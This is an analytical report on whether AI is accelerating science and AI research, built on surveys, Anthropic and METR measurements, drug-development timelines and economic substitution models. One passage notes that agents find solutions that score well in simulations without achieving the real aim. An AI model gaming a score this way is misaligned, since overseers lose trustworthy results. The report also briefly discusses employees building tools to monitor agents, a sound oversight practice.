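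Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's ability to judge how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive chart. METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

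At Anthropic, 130 research staff answered a poll in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside organisation run such surveys instead.

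In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A METR researcher offers two possible explanations (METR, 2026). Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, with engineers spending most of the time saved on other work because extra code is worth little to them. Or it may have sped up much less, with each extra piece of code being worth more. The researcher estimates an overall gain of more than two times, but some colleagues disagree.

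METR's investigation at Anthropic measured the models the company produced rather than its staff's effort, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

| Measurement | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First controlled trial | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
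| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey of technical workers | Early 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4–2 times the value |
| Anthropic staff poll | March 2026 | 4 times the output |
| Anthropic's model capabilities | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement |

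METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gains on messier work are less certain.

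Including recent unreleased models also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models make this reading hard to defend.

A doubling of progress would imply a much larger increase in the speed of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and larger training runs. If the runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to arrive about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter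 equally:

rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, going two to three times faster with the same computing power takes about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is interesting but weak evidence, because the square-root relationship is an assumption and self-reports have been wrong before.

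Delayed human work can easily be mistaken for a contribution from AI. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. AI may have sped up the research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that was already available. That would produce the same sudden fall even if AI had contributed nothing.

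### Results that may not hold at larger scale

Agents can test an idea on a small model with little compute, but the result may not apply to a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a network design that is only 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one in a small training run, but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who saw only the small run might reasonably drop the design. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better.

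Somebody therefore has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test, much as a materials scientist chooses which of 40 candidates gets time on the instrument. Experience and past results on how methods behave as models grow both help with this decision. AI can use those results too, but METR's account suggests that in October 2026 people still led this part of the work. If agents produce more promising small-scale results without getting better at predicting which will hold up at larger scale, the choice becomes harder.

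Changes can also interfere with one another. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was barely a third of that expected from the separate tests, so a laboratory has to test its best ideas together as well as separately. Lean can check a long proof overnight, whereas, according to gw, the usual outside estimate for the largest training runs is three to four months.

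## The cases compared, and what surveys of scientists add

Checking a result takes hours in mathematics, days in weather forecasting and up to a decade in drug development. The table compares the six fields on checking time and other points. Its last four rows give the measures of human input, and a blank cell means none of the studies described above took that measurement.

| | Proteins | Weather | Materials | Biology agents | Mathematics | AI research |
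|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main human input | Measured structures, sequences | Observations, ERA5 | Crystal databases, published recipes | Problem, choice of candidates, experiments | Earlier mathematics, problem statements in Lean | Goals, training tasks, grading rules |
| Once or repeated | Once, plus upkeep | Repeated for every forecast | Databases once, analysis for every sample | Repeated for most results | Mostly once | Repeated as models outgrow the tasks |
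| Validation | New laboratory structure | Later observations | Making the compound and identifying it | Tests on cells, then animals and patients | Computer checks the proof | Benchmark scores, then a large training run |
| Cost and delay of validation | $100,000–300,000 and months to years per structure | Almost free, days | Hours per sample, two years to settle the A-Lab's claims | About $2.6 billion to develop a drug, often a decade | 17 hours to write and check the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean | Small tests are quick, the largest runs take 3–4 months |
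| Who interprets | Biologists | Weather centres, using agreed scores | Chemists | Biologists and doctors | Mathematicians | The developer's researchers |
| Cost share | Curation: 0.4% of the archive's replacement cost | | | | Computing: almost all of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes spending | |
| Time share | | | | | Machine checking: 16% of the Navier–Stokes project | |
| Removal test | 6.1 points out of 100 lost without two sequence databases | Errors 5–10% larger during satellite gaps | | | | Small models need 12 times the computing with 2019 data instead of 2025 data |
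| Marginal test | 13 times as many structures added 0.02 to a score out of 1 | | | | | |

Only seven of the 24 cells in the last four rows contain a figure, and the marginal test, which matters most for forecasts, has just one. The figures also describe different inputs. In the protein column, for example, the 0.4% is for curation and the 6.1 points are for sequence data. For both reasons, the table can't be used to rank the fields by how much their progress depends on human work.

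The A-Lab dispute comes close to testing what happens when human interpretation is removed. If outside chemists had not examined the results, the claim of 41 new compounds might have stood. But the dispute concerns only one paper, which its critics chose because they doubted it.

### What the cases share and where they differ

Every system in the table learned from human-produced data or optimized a human-designed score, and most did both. AlphaEvolve relied mainly on a score, and Co-Scientist mainly on published papers.

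Human scientists share this dependence. A doctoral student also inherits instruments, databases and a problem from other people. The amount of human work each new result still requires matters more for the pace of results, and it varies widely between fields.

One reason is that a system can be wrong more often and still be useful when its answers are quick and cheap to check. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right. A computer can check 1,000 short proofs quickly, but a laboratory that spends five working days on each test, one at a time, would need about 20 years. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik adds that slow tests hold back learning, because agents in biomedicine must learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

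These costs can change a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing a drug has risen.

A test that is easy to run is useful only if it measures what people want to know. Neither the A-Lab's fitting score nor Lean could show whether a result was new.

The fields also differ in how well old data covers new questions. Most new protein domains resemble folds already in the archive, and next week's weather will usually resemble something in ERA5, but a drug that works by a new mechanism may have no close precedent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that records of past events show correlations, not causes, so they can't reliably predict what will happen under new conditions without further assumptions. For example, hospital records might show that patients on a drug live longer, but only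 because doctors prescribed it to healthier patients.

Simulations can sometimes replace missing data, but many are crude approximations, and agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without achieving the real aim. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter out weak candidates before the real experiment.

Strength in one of these respects can make up for weakness in another. No archive contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but checking was easy enough for thousands of agents to search for one. Measuring protein structures is slow, but the archive is good enough that biologists can often use a predicted structure without measuring it first. Drug discovery often lacks both a good archive and an easy way to check results.

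### Are ideas cheap and validation scarce?

Google DeepMind made the general argument in its July 2026 essay, *Conjecture Machines*. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjecture and refutation. The essay argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and relatively cheap, but refuting them is still slow and expensive because it requires laboratories and institutions. It concludes that validation is the new bottleneck and that the gap between conjecture and refutation is widening in most disciplines.

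The essay therefore urges governments to fund automated laboratories and to open existing laboratories to researchers with computational hypotheses. The US National Science Foundation has already committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind drew on interviews with ten of its own staff, and it would benefit from public spending on testing these agents' output because it makes them.

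The biology agents fit this argument best. Experts had to choose which few of the drugs Co-Scientist suggested to test in the laboratory. In materials science, reliable analysis was scarcer than robots to make the compounds.

Mathematics fits less well, and the essay describes it as an exception. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, finding the proof took far more computing than checking it, the reverse of the usual pattern. Mathematicians now lack time to read and understand the proofs, which is a shortage of interpretation. DeBardeleben makes a related point about other fields, where every model call and simulation costs money, so agents have to choose where to spend their budget long before anything reaches a laboratory.

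In weather forecasting, each day's observations test the previous forecasts, so validation is plentiful and inexpensive. Progress there depends more on better starting states and longer records. AI research falls in between, since small tests are cheap but large ones are very expensive.

Another way around the bottleneck is to provide confidence scores, as AlphaFold2 does. Biologists can see which parts of a prediction they can rely on, so they do not have to test every part equally. Vivek Natarajan makes this point in Google DeepMind's essay, which adds that nobody has yet worked out how to give open-ended scientific reasoning equally reliable confidence scores.

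The essay also concedes that "most scientists have no shortage of ideas" and that the hard part is knowing which to pursue. If so, more ideas of the same quality add very little, but choosing better among them could add a lot. A laboratory that can test 20 candidates a year, of which 5% work, finds one success a year, however long its list grows. If an agent ranks the candidates well enough to raise the success rate to 20%, it finds four.

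Protein designers made a gain of this kind when they began using AlphaFold2 to discard bad designs. A shortage of validation is therefore partly due to a lack of good predictions, which AI can help supply.

Even with better predictions, clinical trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues note that precision medicine could make volunteers harder to find. A trial of a treatment designed for a narrow group of patients has fewer people to recruit from, so it may take longer to reach a reliable answer.

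The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Scientific American that automated laboratories can handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

### What 637 scientists reported

The six cases are unusual because companies and journals publicised them. To study more ordinary research, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026, *AI in Science*) sampled about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini, compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They used software to remove educational and non-work conversations from the Gemini data, keep those from occupations in which research is common, and then identify the scientific work among them.

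The surveyed scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the previous two years. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Of those who saved time, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that the share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking can mean running an experiment. In mathematics or computer science, it may mean reading a proof or some code.

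These answers support Google DeepMind's argument, but not as broadly as it is stated. More than half of the scientists did not report a downstream shift. Only about a quarter said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, though the share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

A growing backlog might contain good ideas that deserve more laboratory time, or weak ones that were easy to generate. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it gave them more access to ideas from other disciplines. If the backlog consists mainly of safe projects, clearing it would produce fewer important discoveries than its size suggests.

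The sample probably overrepresents people who like AI, because respondents came from online panels. About 93% of them used AI at least sometimes. By comparison, Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Some of the difference may reflect another year of rapid adoption, and the surveys covered different countries.

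The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate. In METR's first controlled trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when their tasks had taken longer. That trial used early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show that these scientists are wrong, but it is a reason to measure the hours as well as ask for estimates.

Most of the study's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and Google has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Gemini and builds many specialised models. The large time saving suits the company, but commercial interest is less likely to explain the finding about the burden of checking, which is less flattering.

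### What scientists use AI for

Usage records avoid some of the recall errors that affect surveys. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that 42% of the interactions in the Gemini sample involved data analysis and modelling, and 14% involved communicating research. The paper cautions that these figures describe how scientists use AI and do not measure changes in who does the work.

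Anthropic went a step further by comparing usage with estimates of how researchers spend their time. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), its economists examined about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

| Activity | Estimated share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
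|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Generating ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Gathering data takes the most time of the three, yet its share of Claude sessions is less than half its share of researchers' time. Anthropic attributes this to the work often being physical. Coming up with ideas takes only about 7% of researchers' time, so even if hypotheses took no time to produce, this would directly save only a small part of a scientist's working week.

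However, when Anthropic asked 528 scientists which activities mattered most to their results, they ranked generating ideas first and gathering data second. An activity can take little time and still decide whether a project is worth doing. Most respondents were active AI users in life and health sciences, so scientists in other fields might rank the activities differently.

The session counts may also understate AI's part in forming ideas, because a scientist can come up with an idea during a session counted as data analysis. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, looked more closely at this division of labour in more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists who were exploring possible directions often asked the model to propose topics. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the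 model to refine or evaluate it.

Liao and colleagues, two of whom work for OpenAI and one as a paid contractor there, also found that scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This is better evidence of human involvement than hours recalled from memory, but it misses any checking outside the chat, such as repeating a calculation or running an experiment.

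The burden of reading AI output may grow as scientists move from chatbots to agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours in total as its employees. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. They describe human attention as the bottleneck for agent output, and say employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response. Few research groups use agents this heavily, but they may face the same problem later.

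### A famous estimate that nobody should use

One study seemed to provide the evidence that the table lacks. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with different teams receiving it at randomly chosen times. It reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent applications and 17% more product prototypes.

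The paper also appeared to measure the value of human judgement. It claimed that AI had taken over 57% of idea generation, leaving scientists to evaluate the candidates. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could recognise promising materials, while the bottom third gained little. Prominent economists praised the work, and Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it.

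In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy rules.

If the paper's data are unreliable, they support neither the 44% figure nor the finding that AI helps scientists with good judgement most. AI may still help those scientists most, but that claim needs evidence from elsewhere. Readers who find these figures in a forecast or policy paper can check whether its conclusions hold without them.

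### Which percentages the evidence supports

No single percentage describes how much of AI-driven science depends on people. Two sets of figures that look widely applicable are assumptions used to illustrate arguments, not measurements. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight, and uses this split to explain Dario Amodei's estimate of how much AI could speed up biology. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* uses the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time.

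Other percentages are real measurements but narrower in scope. The table's 0.4% for protein curation and 16% for machine checking each cover one step in one case. Anthropic's 28.6% for gathering data estimates a share of working hours across many researchers, and does not show how long any discovery was delayed by a lack of data.

A ratio of hours can be especially misleading. At six agent hours for every employee hour, the human share at Anthropic would be about 14%. But an hour an agent spends trying variations on a program is not equivalent to an hour a researcher spends deciding to cancel the project. The human share would also fall if the company ran twice as many agents on tasks of little value.

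Better figures may come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the AI agents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor the results. If several companies used the same definitions, outsiders could track changes in the division of work between people and AI. But to learn how much the remaining human work contributes, the companies would also have to vary that work and compare the results.

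## How much a remaining human share slows progress

When AI takes over most of a project and people do the rest at their old speed, the human part limits how fast the whole can go. Engineers calculate the limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job's time becomes s times faster and the remainder stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

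1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten months and AI makes eight of them ten times faster. Those eight months shrink to 0.8, the other two stay the same, and the project takes 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI reduced the eight months to nothing, two would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

AI can shorten a project much less when it speeds up only a small part of the work. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, as in Blekhman's example, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. Biomedical researchers also wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and many more for permission to work with animals or patients.

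AI can also add to the human work. Most scientists in Google's survey checked its output. If checking raises the human work in the ten-month project from two months to two and a half, the maximum speedup falls from fivefold to fourfold.

### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills untreated patients within two to three years. It is a useful case because AI helped choose both the drug's target in the body and the molecule, and its developer, Insilico Medicine, has published much of the timeline.

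*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a fibrosis drug that used two programs. The first ranked possible targets using tissue data from patients, published papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The team restricted the search to one broad class of enzymes and to targets new for this disease, and the program ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. The second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, using crystal structures that laboratories had already measured. The team then made and tested the most promising molecules. Liver samples broke down the early ones too quickly, so the team had to improve the design before it had a candidate.

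| Stage | Months | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target to naming a drug candidate | 18 | Yes |
| Drug candidate to first tests in people | 12 | No saving reported |
| Safety tests in healthy volunteers | 16 (assumed) | No saving reported |
| Phase 2a trial, first enrolment to last patient | 14 | No saving reported |
| Last patient to publication | 10 | No saving reported |
| Total | 70 | |

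Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the industry average for the first stage at two and a half to four years, so the project completed that stage 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as average. If the other stages would have taken as long without AI, the whole timeline would have been 82 to 100 months instead of 70, which makes the overall speedup only 1.2 to 1.4 times. If the first stage had taken no time at all, the overall speedup would have been 1.6 to 1.9 times.

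These figures are rough. The industry average comes from the company, and AI may not be responsible for all of the time saved. The company's account doesn't include the length of the tests in healthy volunteers, but assuming ten months instead of 16 would barely change the overall gain.

The Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. The average change was +98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 patients on the placebo.

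The two groups therefore differed by about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the 95% range for this difference between slightly below zero and about 245 ml, so the result is encouraging but does not establish that the drug works. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of research on the disease, also treats the benefit as unconfirmed. Another review, *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects and describes a similar American trial with 60 patients.

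Rentosertib is now in Phase 3, normally the last stage before a company applies for approval. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the start of the trial on 7 July 2026, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose to a patient on 9 September. Nearly two years passed between the last patient finishing Phase 2a and the start of Phase 3, longer than the AI-assisted search for the drug took.

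Some of the slow stages could be shorter even without better AI. For example, enrolling all 71 patients in the Phase 2a trial took nine months, although each patient took the drug for less than three months.

### Inputs that can partly replace each other

Amdahl's law treats the human part as fixed, although extra machine thinking can sometimes reduce the need for it. Economists allow for this with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

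Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, C is machine thinking, H is human or physical input, and a is the weight on machine thinking. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, equals 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows output when the weights are equal (a = 0.5) and H stays at 1.

| Machine thinking (C) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
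|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/C + 0.5). As C grows, 0.5/C shrinks towards zero, so output approaches 2 but never passes it. This is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 and s = C. Any elasticity below one produces a similar ceiling.

At an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling, and machine thinking produces something even if H is zero. That can't be right for a drug trial, which yields nothing without patients. It is more plausible for mathematics, where agents can find a proof and a computer can check it. Output also has no ceiling at an elasticity of exactly 1, but in this example raising output tenfold takes 100 times as much machine thinking.

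### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones believes the elasticity across most of the economy is well below one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as were available to people in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer does calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to run or which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links. He illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026).

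Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a given share of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output grows by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive software would raise total output by less than 1%. They also consider a case where cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive, which would raise output by less than a fifth.

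The results depend heavily on the elasticity. For the same cognitive work, output would rise 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. If machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well, output would rise about 3.6-fold at 0.3 but 20-fold at 0.5. At either elasticity, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%.

The argument has some historical support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, yet economic growth stayed at roughly 2% a year. They obtained these shares by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a method they call "heroic". Their other results are sensitive to it.

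*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Weak links would matter less if AI helped people choose better tests, if more people worked on the remaining steps, or if AI learned to do those steps itself.

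### Choosing better tests

If AI chooses candidates well enough to raise a laboratory's hit rate from 5% to 15%, the laboratory can get as many successes from 100 tests as it previously got from 300, so AI's selection of candidates replaces 200 tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that careful design and small trial runs can reduce the number of large experiments in AI research. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect methods that rank ideas before expensive tests to be very valuable.

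Better selection of what to test can raise the hit rate to at most 100%. If 5% of tests succeed now, perfect selection would yield 20 times as many successes from the same number of tests, and any further increase would require more tests. The practical limit is probably lower, because some outcomes depend on facts that nobody has measured yet.

In drug development, choosing better targets could still matter more than speed. Ren and colleagues observe that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in Phase 2, years later. Suppose one drug candidate in ten succeeds, and better targets raise that to one in five. A company would then need half as many candidates for each successful drug, a twofold gain, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times for rentosertib's faster start. Each drug would still take just as long to pass through its trials.

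One drug is not enough to show whether AI improves the odds of success. To find out, laboratories would also have to test some low-ranked candidates, as a reader proposes in a comment on Blekhman's essay.

### Moving people to the remaining steps

Jones and Tonetti's calculation for infinitely productive machines leaves the amount of other work unchanged, but people who no longer do the automated tasks could help with the rest. In a laboratory of ten people, for example, eight might analyse data and two run experiments, with every project needing both. If AI takes over the analysis and the eight analysts leave, the laboratory completes no more projects than before, because two people still run all the experiments. If the analysts learn to run experiments, it can complete up to five times as many.

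Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and researchers move to the others, the most that research output can rise, even with unlimited AI labour, is a factor of:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of zero and α = 0.8, this gives the fivefold limit for the ten-person laboratory. Tadepalli's main elasticity estimate, 0.61, raises the limit to about 62-fold. If the researchers did not move to other tasks, the limit would be about 12-fold.

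Moving people to the remaining steps works best when they already have the right skills and the steps need little equipment. A programmer can switch to reviewing experiments on language models fairly easily, but a data analyst needs training to operate on mice. Ten people sharing one furnace also can't get five times as much out of it as two people did. In the rentosertib trial, more staff might have found patients sooner by opening more sites, but each patient would still have needed 12 weeks of treatment.

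### A shrinking human share

By Amdahl's law, AI can speed up progress at most fivefold if people still do 20% of the work, tenfold if they do 10%, and twentyfold if they do 5%. A forecast that holds the human share at today's level will be too low if AI keeps learning the remaining steps.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of AI research is shrinking, using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Models become able to do short tasks first. From the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still required people. If people still did 20% of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 8% and a second to about 3%. The Amdahl ceiling on speedup would rise from 5x to 12.5x and then to about 31x. Since 2023, the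 horizon has doubled roughly every 131 days.

The 60% figure is uncertain, because Tadepalli's range for the underlying parameter implies values from 30% to 73%. The calculation also assumes that real research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tests, and that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on its length. Choosing a research direction, for example, may take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

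Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis supports part of this reply. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in American business productivity would have been lost. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks rather than improving them at tasks they already did. Their disagreement with the optimists is therefore largely about pace. In their data, the human share of tasks fell from 67% to 19% over 73 years, while Tadepalli's estimate implies the same proportional fall in the human share of AI research tasks in less than nine months.

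People can also shorten the remaining steps. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To save time elsewhere, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, and recommends that universities and funders make similar changes, such as deciding on grants within four weeks. In Amdahl's terms, these changes reduce the part of the timeline that AI does not speed up, which also makes faster AI more valuable.

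### Researchers and computing power in AI research

AI research needs few physical materials, but it does need computing power for experiments. If thinking can replace much of that computing, a company with many AI researchers could progress quickly on the hardware it already has. Otherwise, the researchers will have to wait to use that hardware.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will use much more computing per employee. Their basic equation is:

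log(computing / staff) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of computing)

If wages double relative to the price of computing, an elasticity of 2.58 means companies use about six times as much computing per employee, while an elasticity of zero means the amount per employee doesn't change.

Whitfill and Wu's basic equation gave an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Computing became cheaper over the period, but models grew so fast that each full-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies may have bought more computing per researcher just to keep running the same number of large experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically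 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The data cannot settle which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much computing on research as on training models. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it uses the ratio to calculate how many large experiments each company could run.

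*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as training, rather than a third as much. The two sources may define research computing differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about this basic input.

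The evidence that some methods help only in large models favours Whitfill and Wu's second version. But researchers also learn a lot from small runs, so an elasticity of zero is probably too low.

Other work mostly assumes an elasticity or borrows one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates research effort as thinking to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3, which implies an elasticity of one. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American spending on research and development. Ten times as much thinking then gives five times as much research effort. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI and the wider economy and applies it to substitution between AI and human researchers. That model leaves out computing for experiments, so the figure doesn't measure whether hardware would hold the researchers back.

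| Source | Inputs that replace each other | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, basic version | Staff and research computing | 2.58 | Data from four AI companies |
| Whitfill and Wu, second version | Staff and large experiments | About 0 | The same data |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Thinking and physical inputs to research | 1 | Assumption |
| Tadepalli | AI and human researchers | 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) | Borrowed from an economic model |
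| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks across the economy | 0.3 | Assumption, also tested at 0.1 and 0.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could get better evidence by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and computing. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would keep the cost down. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both.

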